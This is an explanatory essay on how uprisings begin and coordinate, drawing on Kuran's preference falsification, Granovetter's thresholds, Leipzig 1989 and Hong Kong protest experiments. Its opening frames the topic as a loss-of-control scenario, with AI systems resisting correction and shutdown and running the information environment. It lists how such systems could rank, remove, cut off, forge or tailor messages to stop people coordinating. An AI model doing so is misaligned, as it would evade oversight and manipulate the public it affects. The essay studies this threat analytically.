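# Starting and coordinating mass resistance when AI shapes the information environment

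## How uprisings start, and what AI control of information could change

Loss of control is a hypothetical situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people meant to direct them, and nobody can correct the systems or shut them down. In some versions, humanity does not survive. In the version relevant to mass resistance, many people survive, but the systems run much of the information environment. This environment includes all the ways people learn what is happening and what others think, from news, feeds, messages and chatbots to conversation and what they see for themselves. The scenario raises the question of whether people could still find out that many others wanted the systems gone, agree on when and where to act, and act together.

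A system with that reach could do five things to messages:

- rank them, so that news of a protest sits too far down a feed for most people to reach it;
- remove them, so that a call to gather disappears before many have read it;
- cut them off, by stopping internet or phone service for a district or a whole country;
- forge them, for instance by making a video of a crowd that never met;
- tailor them, so that each person sees a different version, picked for its likely effect on that person.

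Governments have already done most of this with human censors and cruder tools, and the results are the closest thing we have to evidence about the AI case. Interpreting them requires some theory, because the start of an uprising surprises even the people who take part in it.

### Why discontent stays hidden

In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but sixteen months later he had left the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the movement against him, publicly declared the monarchy finished, yet in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would hold on. As late as that December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) collects these details and similar ones from France in 1789 and Russia in 1917. Lenin told a Swiss audience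 early in 1917 that men of his age would not live to see the explosion, and the Russian monarchy fell that February.

Kuran's explanation is preference falsification: people state in public a political preference that differs from the one they hold in private, because of pressure or fear. In his model each person has a private preference, x, on a scale from 0 (full agreement with the government) to 1 (full agreement with the opposition), and has to side openly with one or the other. Her reputation depends on the choice. Supporters of each side reward their own, and a side with more supporters has more to give. She also pays a price in integrity, the discomfort of professing what she does not believe, and this price rises with the distance between her public stance and x. Let S be the share of people she expects to side with the opposition. She joins it when

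F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the reputational rewards of backing the opposition and the government, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, until at some value of S the balance tips. The stronger her private opposition, the lower that value. Kuran leaves out whatever she would gain from living under a different government, since one ordinary person's stance has almost no effect on which government she gets.

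A person who hates the regime may therefore applaud it for years, and anyone who watches her, including neighbours who may be pretending too, will count her among its supporters. Kuran points out that she could in principle poll her fellow citizens, but polls take time and money, and the benefit would go mostly to others. She knows her own opinion and perhaps those of some relatives and close friends, which is a poor basis for guessing what a whole country thinks. Governments that run polls have a reason to hide them. Kuran's later article on Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never* (1991), cites a Czechoslovak government bulletin on public opinion. Every issue carried a reminder to researchers to keep it from the public, "which means not even for your friends and acquaintances".

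Discontent alone therefore doesn't start an uprising. In one of Kuran's worked cases, a fifth of the population holds the strongest private opposition the scale allows, yet nobody protests because the first to do so would be alone. He also cites Snyder and Tilly, who in 1972 found no correlation between mass discontent in France and the level of collective violence there from 1830 to 1960. The study covers only one country, and discontent in the 1830s is hard to measure, but the finding counts against the idea that discontent is enough to cause a revolt.

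A change in S can start an uprising if enough people are privately ready. Kuran compares two imaginary societies in which nobody openly opposes the government. In the first, open opposition would rise to 80 percent if people expected more than half the population to join. In the second, it would rise to 100 percent if they expected more than 20 percent to join. Kuran subtracts the required rise in expected opposition from the resulting rise in actual opposition to get a "revolutionary potential" of 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second, though the two would look the same to an observer in the street. He also describes a society with a potential of zero, where no shift in expectations could bring a revolution because fewer people would join than expected, whatever level of support they expected. Accurate news about what other people think would therefore be of little use to an opposition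 there.

The rewards and punishments for joining the opposition can change too. Kuran attributes the French and Iranian revolutions largely to governments easing their repression, which made joining less risky and let people hear more criticism from one another.

### Crowds, thresholds and cascades

A person tips when S reaches her threshold, the share of other people she must see join before she joins too. The sociologist Granovetter had built a theory of crowds on this idea a decade earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). His main example was riots, but he thought the same reasoning would apply to strikes, migration, the spread of rumours and audiences walking out of boring lectures.

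Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A chain like this is a cascade, in which each group that joins brings the visible number of rioters up to the next group's threshold.

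If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, one person would still break the window, but the riot would end there because everyone else would join only after at least two others had. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe a crowd of radicals in the first square and a deranged troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

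The general rule is short. Write C(r) for the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r(t) has joined by one moment, then the share at the next is

r(t + 1) = C(r(t))

and the crowd stops growing where C(r) = r. Nobody can find that point from the average threshold. Granovetter gives 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve around 25 and then widens the curve little by little. The final number of rioters creeps up to about six. When the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, passes roughly 12.2, the number leaps to nearly 100. He could think of no sociological reason for the leap, which comes out of the arithmetic alone. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) takes up the case of a single instigator again, and concentrates on the same feature, minor changes in thresholds that lead to very different outcomes.

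Luck also plays a part. Suppose that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where people's thresholds are evenly spread, as in the first square. About 37 percent of these crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody will riot. Another 14 percent will contain one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1, and will stop at one rioter. So about half the crowds will produce at most one rioter, even though the city is full of potential rioters.

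In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applies the same device to political opposition in a society of ten people. Their thresholds, as percentages of the population, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so opposition starts at 10 percent. Everyone else needs to see at least 20 percent before joining, so it stays there and the regime looks safe. Suppose one of the two people with a threshold of 20 becomes slightly bolder and their threshold falls to 10, while the other nine people's thresholds stay the same. That person joins, which raises opposition to 20 percent, enough for the remaining person with a threshold of 20. At 30 percent the next person joins, and the others follow one at a time until opposition reaches 90 percent. Only the person who wants to see everyone else move first holds out.

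If the other person with a threshold of 20 had needed 30, the same change would have raised opposition to only 20 percent, because nobody else would have joined at that level.

### How far to trust the models

Both examples assume that everybody can see everybody else and gives each the same weight. Granovetter knew this was unrealistic. He notes that the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles was really more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days and a wide area. He tried counting friends double. A person with a threshold of 50 percent would stay out of a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined. But if she has 20 friends there and 15 of them have joined, she in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins too. When he and his co-workers simulated many patterns of friendship, the first square, in which all 100 had rioted, most often ended with a single rioter. The altered square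 rarely went above five or ten. So the pattern of who notices whom can matter more than what people want, and a ranked feed is largely a way of setting that pattern.

A harder problem is that nobody can measure a person's threshold in advance. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) observes that researchers, lacking measurements, usually assume that thresholds follow a bell curve, and that plausible bell curves tend to predict that either no one acts or the whole population does. Most real protests fall in between. The blogger Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complained that commentators on the Arab Spring had moved far from Granovetter's version of the theory and left out important things. A model whose main quantities become known only after an event can fit almost any event. Kuran accepts a version of this criticism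 and predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise the world. The models are good evidence that a small change in what people see of one another can have a very large effect, but they are little help in predicting when it will.

They also assume that people are more likely to join a protest when they expect others to. Researchers in Hong Kong have tested this assumption on real protests.

### What a false number can do

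In Kuran's model, people act on how many others they expect to protest, and the actual number matters only insofar as it affects that expectation. *An agent based model of centralized institutions*, which studies revolts against authorities that punish dissent, states that a cascade can occur only if people know how others are acting. Someone who controls information could therefore change shown turnout, the number of protesters people believe there are, without changing anyone's private opinion.

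In the version of the society of ten with one threshold lowered to 10, hiding the first dissenter from view would prevent the whole cascade. The second person would see nobody protesting and stay home, leaving opposition at 10 percent. Tailored reports could do the same even after a real crowd had formed, by giving each person a figure for opposition slightly below her own threshold. That would take a good estimate of every individual's threshold, which nobody has today, and it would fail with anyone who could see the crowd from her window.

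Forgery can start an uprising as well as prevent one. In the original society, where the uprising stalled at 10 percent, a false report that 20 percent have joined brings out both people with a threshold of 20. Together with the first dissenter, they make up a real 30 percent, and the cascade then runs to 90 percent without further false reports. Opposition leaders have long done something similar. In Kuran's account, Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince the Shah's supporters that the Shah would soon fall, though Khomeini privately doubted it.

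Hiding dissent may also be risky for whoever hides it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of research on how people learn from watching one another, describes a model in which even a small protest can reveal very strong opposition if it is larger than people expected, and the protest then grows explosively. If that is right, once a system had convinced everyone that nobody objects, a few hundred people protesting openly could be enough to exceed expectations. This leaves open how often a few hundred people would manage to protest openly.

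### Common knowledge and focal points

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose a woman e-mails ten colleagues to propose that they all refuse weekend work. If she leaves the addresses visible, each reader can see who else has the message, and can see that the others see this too. If she hides the addresses, all ten still read the proposal, but it isn't common knowledge, because none of them can tell whether the other nine have read it.

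Suppose that two of the colleagues, Ana and Ben, both want to refuse, but each will do it only if sure that the other will. Each learns from a private note that the other shares the grievance. But Ana does not know that Ben has had a note. For all she knows, he thinks she is content and will come in on Saturday, so he will come in too. Since she might be refusing alone, she comes in. Ben reasons the same way, and both work on Saturday.

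If Ana is told about Ben's note, she still has to wonder whether Ben knows about hers, because if he does not, he will still expect her to give in. Each further private message resolves one such doubt but leaves another. A single remark made aloud, with both of them in the room, removes all these doubts at once. Real people do not follow such chains of reasoning very far, and many will act on a good guess, so they need less certainty than this logic requires. Still, the logic explains why nobody may act on a fact that everyone knows privately.

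A feed that differs from person to person is like the e-mail with hidden addresses. Even when it carries a true report of a protest, the reader cannot tell who else has seen it, whereas people standing in a square can see who else is there.

People who are willing to protest still have to get to the same square. A focal point is a time, place or sign that people choose without discussion because each expects the others to choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, with dead phones, will quite likely both walk to the big clock. It is no better a place to stand than any other, but each can guess that the other will think of it. In the same way, people across a city can guess that others will go to the main square on a well-known anniversary. Since they don't need a message on the day, there is no message to rank lower, remove or cut off. But a focal point depends on dates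 and habits that people already share, and police who know them can also guess where to wait.

### What an uprising needs

On this account, an uprising needs a shared grievance, knowledge that others share it, and an agreed time and place. The last of these may not be necessary. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), which draws its lessons from the Tunisian uprising, concludes that where poverty and repression have made a society ready to revolt, one person's rebellion can spread through all of it without prior coordination.

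Petrograd in February 1917 supports this up to a point. Kuran recounts that on the day the revolution began, rumours of a shortage had put many residents in food queues, a lockout had left 20,000 workers in the streets, and hundreds of off-duty soldiers were out looking for something to do. Then women workers left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Nobody had arranged for these groups to meet, although the date had brought the women out. The crowd they formed brought down the dynasty within four days. A plan, a habit or an accident can give people a time and place to gather. Without any of these, people who would have joined one another never get the chance to find that out.

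Any of the three requirements can fail on its own, so a government or AI system that could do nothing about the grievance might still keep people from learning how many others share it, or from gathering. In Leipzig in 1989, weekly demonstrations grew even though the state ran the press.

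## Leipzig, 1989: a weekly demonstration that grew under a state press

In June 1953 half a million East Germans joined a revolt against the communist government, and the authorities crushed it. They announced 25 deaths, but *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) cites archive material released after German unification which suggests that hundreds may have died. The country had no more mass demonstrations until the autumn of 1989, when crowds in Leipzig, a city of about half a million people, marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays. The Berlin Wall fell three days after the largest march.

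### Ten Mondays

On 4 September about 1,200 people gathered outside St Nicholas Church (the Nikolaikirche) with banners calling for an open country. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party) recounts that agents of the Stasi, the secret police, tore down the banners and tried to break up the crowd. A week later they arrested many of the demonstrators.

On 25 September police lines closed the streets leading to the market square, so the people coming out of the church went to another large square, where others who had been waiting in the side streets joined them. About 5,000 people then marched along the ring road around the city centre, which no demonstration had done before. The police did nothing, apparently because they were surprised, according to *September 25, 1989*, by the Museum in der Runden Ecke in Leipzig's former Stasi headquarters. The marchers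 got as far as Richard-Wagner-Platz and turned back for no obvious reason.

The next Monday, 2 October, up to 20,000 people marched, according to the museum's estimate in *October 2, 1989*, and the security forces tried to block their way. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, by the usual estimate, and the security forces let them march. The crowd on 16 October probably passed 100,000. Two days later Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, resigned in favour of Egon Krenz. An estimated 250,000 people marched on 23 October, many of them to protest Krenz's appointment, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. Turnout peaked on 6 November at more than 300,000, the figure in Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997).

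All these numbers are rough. Lohmann worked from chronicles, participants' diaries and newspapers from both German states. For early October, Deutschlandmuseum gives a crowd of about 10,000, half the highest estimate for 2 October. The crowd grew about sixtyfold in six weeks, so an error of that size hardly changes the general story. It matters more for testing theories about why the crowd grew from one Monday to the next.

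Leipzig's marches drew more people in total, and a larger share of the local population, than those of any other city. The largest single demonstration of the autumn was in East Berlin, on 4 November.

### A time and place that nobody had to announce

A small congregation had met at the Nikolaikirche every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. By 1989 anyone in Leipzig who wanted to find other discontented people knew when and where to look. The service was legal, so people had an excuse for being near the church, and someone who was not ready to protest could watch from a side street. On 25 September some of those onlookers joined a march.

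Karl-Dieter Opp, a sociologist who studied the demonstrations with several colleagues, described this as a perfect example of a focal point. Once the marches had begun, each one also set the date of the next, so nobody had to circulate a leaflet that the Stasi could intercept.

The arrangement depended on the church, which did not always support the protesters. According to *Leipzig Awakens*, Friedrich Magirius, a senior Protestant clergyman in the city, stopped opposition groups from running the Monday prayer in September 1988. People still kept gathering on Mondays.

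### What people learn from a crowd

Lohmann, a political scientist, starts from the fact that each citizen knows only some of the facts about a government. One person has seen a factory run out of materials, and another has had a son arrested. Neither can tell whether their experience is typical. They could ask around, but complaining is so easy that complaints are weak evidence, and in a country full of informers people have reason to watch what they say.

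People who march can lose their jobs or their freedom, so their decision to march is evidence that they have strong reasons. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a political leader who uses the size of a protest to judge what citizens know. The leader has to allow for the fact that some extremists will march whatever they have learned, in the hope of swaying the decision. Other people have relevant information but stay at home, so the leader never learns what they know.

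Observers therefore pay attention to who is marching. Committed dissidents would march against almost any version of the government, so a thousand of them reveal little about it. If tram drivers and schoolteachers with no record of opposition also march, the government has probably lost support among moderates. Observers also compare the size of the crowd with what they expected. If they expected 2,000 marchers and 5,000 come, they have reason to think worse of the government. If they expected 10,000, the same turnout would suggest that the movement is weakening.

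The following week, people use this new information to decide again whether to march. Some who had been unsure about the government now think it is bad enough to justify the risk, so the crowd grows and its makeup changes. Lohmann calls this an informational cascade. By November, in her account, the marches had publicly exposed so much of what the government had hidden that the government was no longer viable. The demonstrations resumed in several waves, bringing the total to 42 marches by April 1991, but slowly died away as people had less to learn from them.

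In Kuran's account, people already dislike the government, and a growing opposition makes it safer to admit this. In Lohmann's model, a crowd can also change what people privately think of the government. People in her model march partly to affect the outcome, a motive that Kuran leaves out.

It may seem irrational for one person among 70,000 to think that she matters. Lohmann answers with a small example. Ten people can overthrow a government if at least three of them revolt, and success is worth 1 to every one of them, including those who stayed at home. Each knows her own cost of revolting, a random number between 0 and 1, but not the costs of the others. Joining is worthwhile if her cost is lower than the chance that she turns failure into success, which happens when exactly two of the other nine revolt. Suppose everyone revolts when her own cost is below some cut-off c. The chance that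 exactly two of the nine do so is

36c²(1 − c)⁷

and the cut-off has to equal that chance. Three values satisfy this: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. At 0 nobody ever revolts. At 0.036 each person has a 3.6 percent chance of revolting, and the revolt succeeds about once in 200 tries. At 0.282 it succeeds more than half the time. The people have the same wishes and the same range of costs throughout, and only their expectations of one another differ.

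In the same example, if five of the others are sure to revolt, the sixth person adds nothing and may as well stay at home. This is awkward for organisers, because expecting a larger crowd can keep people away, the opposite of what happens in Granovetter's square.

A government that controls the news could interfere with this learning by misreporting how many people marched or who they were. For example, a newspaper that describes a crowd of schoolteachers as hooligans encourages readers to dismiss the marchers as people who would have caused trouble anyway.

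### What East Germans said afterwards

Kuran arranged for Allensbach, a West German polling institute, to include a question about the revolution in a survey of East Germans in February and March 1990. *Now out of Never* reports that few respondents said they had foreseen it. The share who actually had may have been even smaller, since psychological experiments that Kuran cites show that people who know how something turned out tend to exaggerate how well they predicted it.

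The survey supports Kuran's claim that the revolution was unexpected more than it supports his explanation, which is that people had been hiding their opinions from one another. Hidden opinions would have led to widespread surprise, but East Germans would have been just as surprised if everyone had known about the discontent and nobody had known what Moscow or the police would do.

To find out why people had marched, Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents in November and December 1990, and also interviewed 209 members of opposition groups, for *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*. Opp and Gern (1993) analysed the residents' answers in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*. Political discontent, weighted by how much influence people thought they personally had, was the only motive tested that had a major effect on whether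 they demonstrated. Expecting repression made no difference. Incentives to take part were concentrated in circles of friends, and opposition groups had little ability to create them.

A leader of New Forum in Leipzig, the best-known opposition group, similarly recalled that people came to him to sign up, but almost nobody would take the personal risk of doing real political work. In Opp and Gern's "spontaneous coordination model", people with similar grievances reach the same decision and go to the same obvious place. Friends make this easier because they can speak frankly and go together. The Stasi could arrest a group's leaders, but it would have struggled to arrest every set of friends who might walk into town on a Monday.

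The finding about influence fits Lohmann's model better than Kuran's, because it suggests that people marched partly to change the outcome. Opp's explanation was that people overestimate their influence, but Lohmann objected that her model produces revolts without that mistake. In her example, overconfidence also doesn't reliably bring more people out. When all ten people overrated their influence by 10 percent, the high cut-off rose from 0.282 to 0.297, but the low one fell from 0.036 to 0.032.

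Her more damaging complaint about the survey itself was that by late 1990 everyone interviewed knew the marches had succeeded. If the marches had failed, they might well have answered differently when asked whether they had thought they could make a difference. The finding on repression has the same weakness, since it is easy to play down a danger a year after it failed to materialise. The evidence about friends seems more reliable, because people are more likely to remember who they went with than how frightened they were.

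### Does the theory explain too much?

A review essay on 1989 in The New York Review of Books repeats a scholar's remark that no one had foreseen the revolution, but everyone could explain it afterwards. Cascade theories are open to the same criticism. If the marches had died out after 2 October, Kuran could have said that thresholds were too high, and Lohmann that too few moderates had come. In her ten-person example, the same starting conditions can lead to no revolt, a weak one or a strong one.

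In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) stood by his prediction of further surprises. In the same journal symposium, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that prediction is possible with the right theory and accurate data, citing his own forecast of the Soviet Union's demise as an example.

In *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, Kurzman (2004) sets a stricter standard for explanation than Kuran does. He studied the Iranian Revolution of 1979 and found that people acted on their best guesses about what others would do, and that these guesses could change dramatically within a short time. He argues that explaining an event means claiming that anyone who had known its causes in advance would have expected it. If neither participants nor observers could predict how the guesses would change, that claim fails, however well we understand what people went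 through.

This objection defeats any claim that a cascade theory explains why the breakthrough came in Leipzig in October. But the theories also make narrower claims that evidence could contradict. Lohmann's theory would be doubtful if crowds of known dissidents had moved public opinion as much as crowds of ordinary people, or if turnout had stayed high long after everyone had learned what they could from the marches. Turnout did decline, but Lohmann knew this when she wrote, and most theories would predict that a movement shrinks after winning its main demand.

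### Moscow, the border and 9 October

Some historians put much less weight on what East Germans believed about one another. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had made protest less risky, as Lohmann herself accepts. In the summer tens of thousands of people left for the West through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The East German leadership had publicly supported the killing of protesters in China that June, and a massacre in Leipzig on 9 October was a real possibility. If it had happened, there might have been no march on 16 October. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* is sympathetic to the idea that governments depend on popular consent, but it warns that the power of protest does not fully explain the revolution.

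Soviet restraint can't fully explain the growth in the crowd either. Gorbachev had been in office since 1985, and his policy did not change enough between 25 September and 9 October to account for a crowd more than ten times as large. Restraint depended partly on how fast events moved. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran suggests that a slower revolution might have given Soviet conservatives time to remove Gorbachev and send in the army.

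Emigration is harder to separate from the beliefs in Lohmann's model, because leaving was also risky and visible. In a sample of people who emigrated between August and November 1989, 35 percent of those looking for a job had not found one by the following winter. People who saw their neighbours take that risk learned something about what those neighbours thought of the country. The Museum in der Runden Ecke credits the exodus with prompting more people to protest openly at home. The government closed the border on 3 October, and the next Monday's march drew about 70,000 people. Some of them may have wanted to leave and lost the chance, though the dates alone can't show this.

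The most serious difficulty for the cascade account is that police behaviour could also explain the growing crowds. When the police stood by on 25 September, people in Leipzig learned both that thousands of others would march and that marchers could go home unharmed. Either lesson could explain a larger crowd the following week, so crowd counts can't separate them. Lohmann acknowledges that a fuller model would let people judge how repressive the government was from how the police behaved. Opp and Gern found that expected repression made no difference, which would favour the first explanation if people's memories of fear were reliable.

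### Starting without a free press

The local party newspaper, the *Leipziger Volkszeitung*, could not ignore the marches for long. Lohmann cites reports on page 10 the day after the march of 25 September and on the front page the day after the march of 16 October. By then tens of thousands of people had seen a march for themselves. The ring road passes the main railway station, so commuters could estimate the size of the crowd and tell their friends. Many could also watch West German television. In Lohmann's view, opinion polls made little difference because most of the public never saw the results.

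All of this worked best in Leipzig itself. The first few thousand marchers needed only a shared local habit and streets where they could see one another. The state left both in place, though it could have cancelled the Monday services or sealed off the city centre before the crowds became large.

Leipzig is also a case people study because the protesters won. The state ran the newspapers in 1953 too, when half a million East Germans joined a revolt. That revolt failed because the authorities used force, which they held back in Leipzig.

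## Hong Kong's protest experiments: do people come when they learn that others will?

Leipzig's crowd counts can't show whether people came because others had or because the police stood aside. An experiment can isolate the effect of expected turnout by changing only what some people believe about it. When economists ran one in Hong Kong in 2016, students who learned that more of their classmates planned to march than they had thought became less likely to march themselves, the opposite of what Granovetter's threshold model predicts.

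### Who else is watching

Any theory in which people follow a crowd has to explain how they learn about the crowd. In *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, Chwe (1998) starts from the claim that people need common knowledge to solve a coordination problem, and uses it to explain seemingly unrelated customs. A mass ceremony gives a ruler power partly because everyone present can see everyone else attending. People coordinate more easily when they talk in an inward-facing circle, because each can see that the others are paying attention. Companies whose products are worth more to a buyer when other people have them tend to advertise on popular, expensive television shows, where each viewer can assume that millions of others are watching. Chwe (2001) makes the case at book length in *Rational Ritual*.

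A 2000 paper by Chwe applies similar reasoning to networks of acquaintances. Suppose four people would each protest only if at least three of the four did, and each knows only how her own friends feel. The friendships form a ring, so Carla and Eva are each friends with Dev and Finn but not with each other. Carla knows that Dev and Finn are willing, which makes three with her. But for all she knows, Eva supports the government. In that case Dev would know of only two willing people, Carla and himself, and would probably stay at home. Everyone faces the same doubt, so nobody goes.

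Now suppose there are still four friendships, but Carla, Dev and Eva are all friends with one another and Finn is friends only with Eva. Carla, Dev and Eva will protest, because each knows that the other two know about all three of them. Finn will stay at home.

Laboratory experiments support the distinction between private and common knowledge. In a design used by the psychologist Steven Pinker and several colleagues, two strangers each choose between a small safe payment and a larger one that they receive only if both choose it. People try for the larger payment more often when a public announcement has told both of them about it than when each has learned of it privately. Participants risk only a little money, so the experiments are better evidence of how people reason than of how they behave when they face the police. In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, Pinker extends the idea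 to financial bubbles and to "revolutions that come out of nowhere".

### A regime of unknown strength

People deciding whether to join an uprising also have to judge how strong the government is. Economists often model this as a global game, in which everyone receives slightly different information about the same unknown fact.

Let θ be the regime's strength, measured as the share of the population that has to attack before it falls. A citizen who attacks pays a cost c and gains 1 if the regime falls. One who stays at home gets nothing either way. Nobody sees θ. Each citizen sees a signal x, which is θ plus some random noise of typical size σ, and attacks if x is below a cutoff x\*. The share who attack is then Φ((x\* − θ)/σ), where Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve lying below a given point. The regime falls if this share is larger than θ, so the strength at which it just survives,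 θ\*, satisfies

θ\* = Φ((x\* − θ\*)/σ)

A citizen whose signal is exactly x\* must be undecided, which means that she puts the chance of success at c:

Φ((θ\* − x\*)/σ) = c

If citizens have no other information about θ, the two values of Φ add up to 1, and therefore

θ\* = 1 − c

When attacking costs 0.4, every regime weaker than 0.6 falls. A regime of strength 0.7 survives, even though it would fall if everyone attacked, and every attacker would gain. Unlike Lohmann's ten-person example, the global game has only one outcome, because citizens with differing signals cannot all share the same optimistic or pessimistic expectation.

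In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013), the regime can pay to add a hidden amount to every citizen's signal and so look stronger than it is. Citizens are rational and know it can do this, but they can't subtract the bias because they don't know how large it is. A very weak regime doesn't spend money on propaganda, since it will fall anyway, while one that propaganda can just save spends a lot. A citizen with a discouraging signal therefore can't tell a strong regime from a middling one that has inflated the signals.

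A 2007 draft found that propaganda works when people's signals are precise enough. One reason is that precise signals lie close together, so a modest bias pushes nearly everyone past the cutoff at once. The 2011 version distinguishes the quantity of information from its reliability, which is roughly how hard it is for the regime to bend. Once people have enough information, more of it helps the regime survive, while greater reliability hurts it. A given percentage rise in reliability hurts the regime exactly twice as much as the same rise in quantity helps it. A technology that raises both by the same percentage would therefore weaken the regime, but many extra messages from sources the regime controls would strengthen it.

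These results assume that each citizen has more reason to attack when she expects others to, which makes citizens' choices strategic complements. If expecting others to come makes a person more likely to stay at home, the choices are strategic substitutes. Which case applies depends largely on who benefits from success. In the global game above, only the people who attacked gain when the regime falls. If everyone gains, a person who expects a large crowd can leave the risk to others, like the sixth rebel in Lohmann's example.

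### The march of 1 July 2016

Britain returned Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997, and the city's democrats held a yearly protest march on the anniversary. The marches sometimes succeeded. After about 500,000 people marched in 2003, the government withdrew a national security bill. Because the march fell on the same date each year, researchers could ask people about the next one before it happened.

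For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues surveyed undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology three times. On 24 June 2016 they asked the students whether they planned to march, what percentage of the others in the study planned to, and what percentage would actually go. A guess within 2 percentage points of the truth earned HK$10, a little over one US dollar. About 17 percent of the students said they would march or probably would. On average, students guessed that 15.8 percent of the others planned to, but individual guesses varied widely.

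On 30 June, the day before the march, a random two-thirds of the students were reminded of their guess about planned attendance and then told the true figure, 17 percent. All the students could then revise their guesses about actual attendance. On 15 July they reported whether they had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who completed all three surveys and were born in Hong Kong or moved there before high school.

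Telling people the truth raises expectations among those who guessed too low and lowers them among those who guessed too high. These effects could cancel out in an average, so the researchers also analysed the groups separately. Multiplying each group's percentage by its size gives the number of students who marched.

| | Guessed below 17% | Guessed above 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Students not told / told | 288 / 585 | 113 / 248 |
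| Effect of the message on expected attendance | up 4.5 points | down 9.5 points |
| Marched, among those not told | 3.5% (10 students) | 0.9% (1 student) |
| Marched, among those told | 1.4% (8 students) | 7.3% (18 students) |

In both groups, the message moved students' attendance in the opposite direction from their expectations of turnout. Across both groups combined, a student who expected turnout among the other students to be one percentage point higher was about 0.55 percentage points less likely to go herself. The researchers warn against reading that figure too literally, since the message also changed how many people students expected to turn out from the rest of Hong Kong.

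The march was smaller than expected, and only 37 of the 1,234 students went. If five more of the 113 uninformed high guessers had gone, the gap in that group would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. The researchers tested whether chance could explain the results by randomly reassigning the message 10,000 times, and the results closely matched those of their ordinary significance tests. The evidence is strong for the high guessers and weaker for the low guessers, whose response is significant only at the 10 percent level.

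The students reported their own attendance, which they might have had reason to hide. To test how honest they were, Cantoni and colleagues compared direct answers to sensitive questions with a method that estimates how common a view is without revealing who holds it. The two gave similar figures for support for Hong Kong's independence, but support for political violence was about 22 percent when students were asked directly and about 39 percent by the indirect method. Students would probably still admit to attending a peaceful march. A wish to please the researchers doesn't easily explain the result either, because students who took the message as a hint would have followed the crowd.

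The team offers three possible reasons for the result. Marchers may need a certain number of people to make their point, and a student who thinks the march will reach that number anyway can stay home. The students also believed that a larger march was more likely to bring a violent crackdown. The third reason is that attending a small march is a stronger signal of a person's convictions. The evidence for this is that the high guessers who marched after learning the truth had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did. The study had too few marchers to establish any of these explanations.

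### Guesses and expectations

The way students were paid for accurate guesses allows another interpretation of the results. To win the HK$10, a student should guess the turnout she thinks most likely, which is the mode of her beliefs. But her decision to march should depend on the mean, which takes into account every turnout she thinks possible. Canen and Chakraborty (2022) show in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* that new information can move the mode and the mean in opposite directions.

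In Canen and Chakraborty's illustration, a person guesses 14 percent because she thinks it the most likely figure, but she sees some chance of a much higher one, so her mean is 27 percent. If she learns that the true figure is 17 percent, her guess goes up and her mean comes down. If she then stays at home, her choice would fit strategic complements, because she had begun to expect a smaller crowd, but it would look as though the prospect of a larger one had put her off. Canen and Chakraborty fitted a simple model of beliefs to the Hong Kong data and estimated that for 34.8 percent of beliefs, the guess and the mean would have moved in opposite directions.

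Cantoni and colleagues had acknowledged that their payments rewarded reporting the mode, but noted that the mode and mean are the same if beliefs are symmetric with a single peak. The objection weakens the result for low guessers more. Canen and Chakraborty's estimate assumes that beliefs follow single-peaked beta distributions, curves whose mean always lies between the mode and 50 percent. Under that assumption, anyone who guessed above 17 percent also had a mean above 17 percent, and the message would have lowered both. The estimate therefore gives no reason to doubt the direction of the high guessers' response, which is the stronger half of the evidence.

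Reversing that half requires more unusual beliefs. Canen and Chakraborty construct an example in which a student thinks 30 percent is the most likely figure, but the mean of the student's belief is only 16.45 percent. Some students may have thought this way, but the data don't show that many did.

### Germany, and the effect of friends

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, adapted the Hong Kong design for the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, and told a random two-thirds of them what share of respondents in their city planned or were inclined to attend, which ranged from 32.5 to 36.7 percent. About 11 percent of the sample attended, or about 166 people, which is more protesters than in the Hong Kong sample. A rise of one percentage point in the share of others a person expected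 to attend lowered that person's own chance of attending by 0.67 percentage points.

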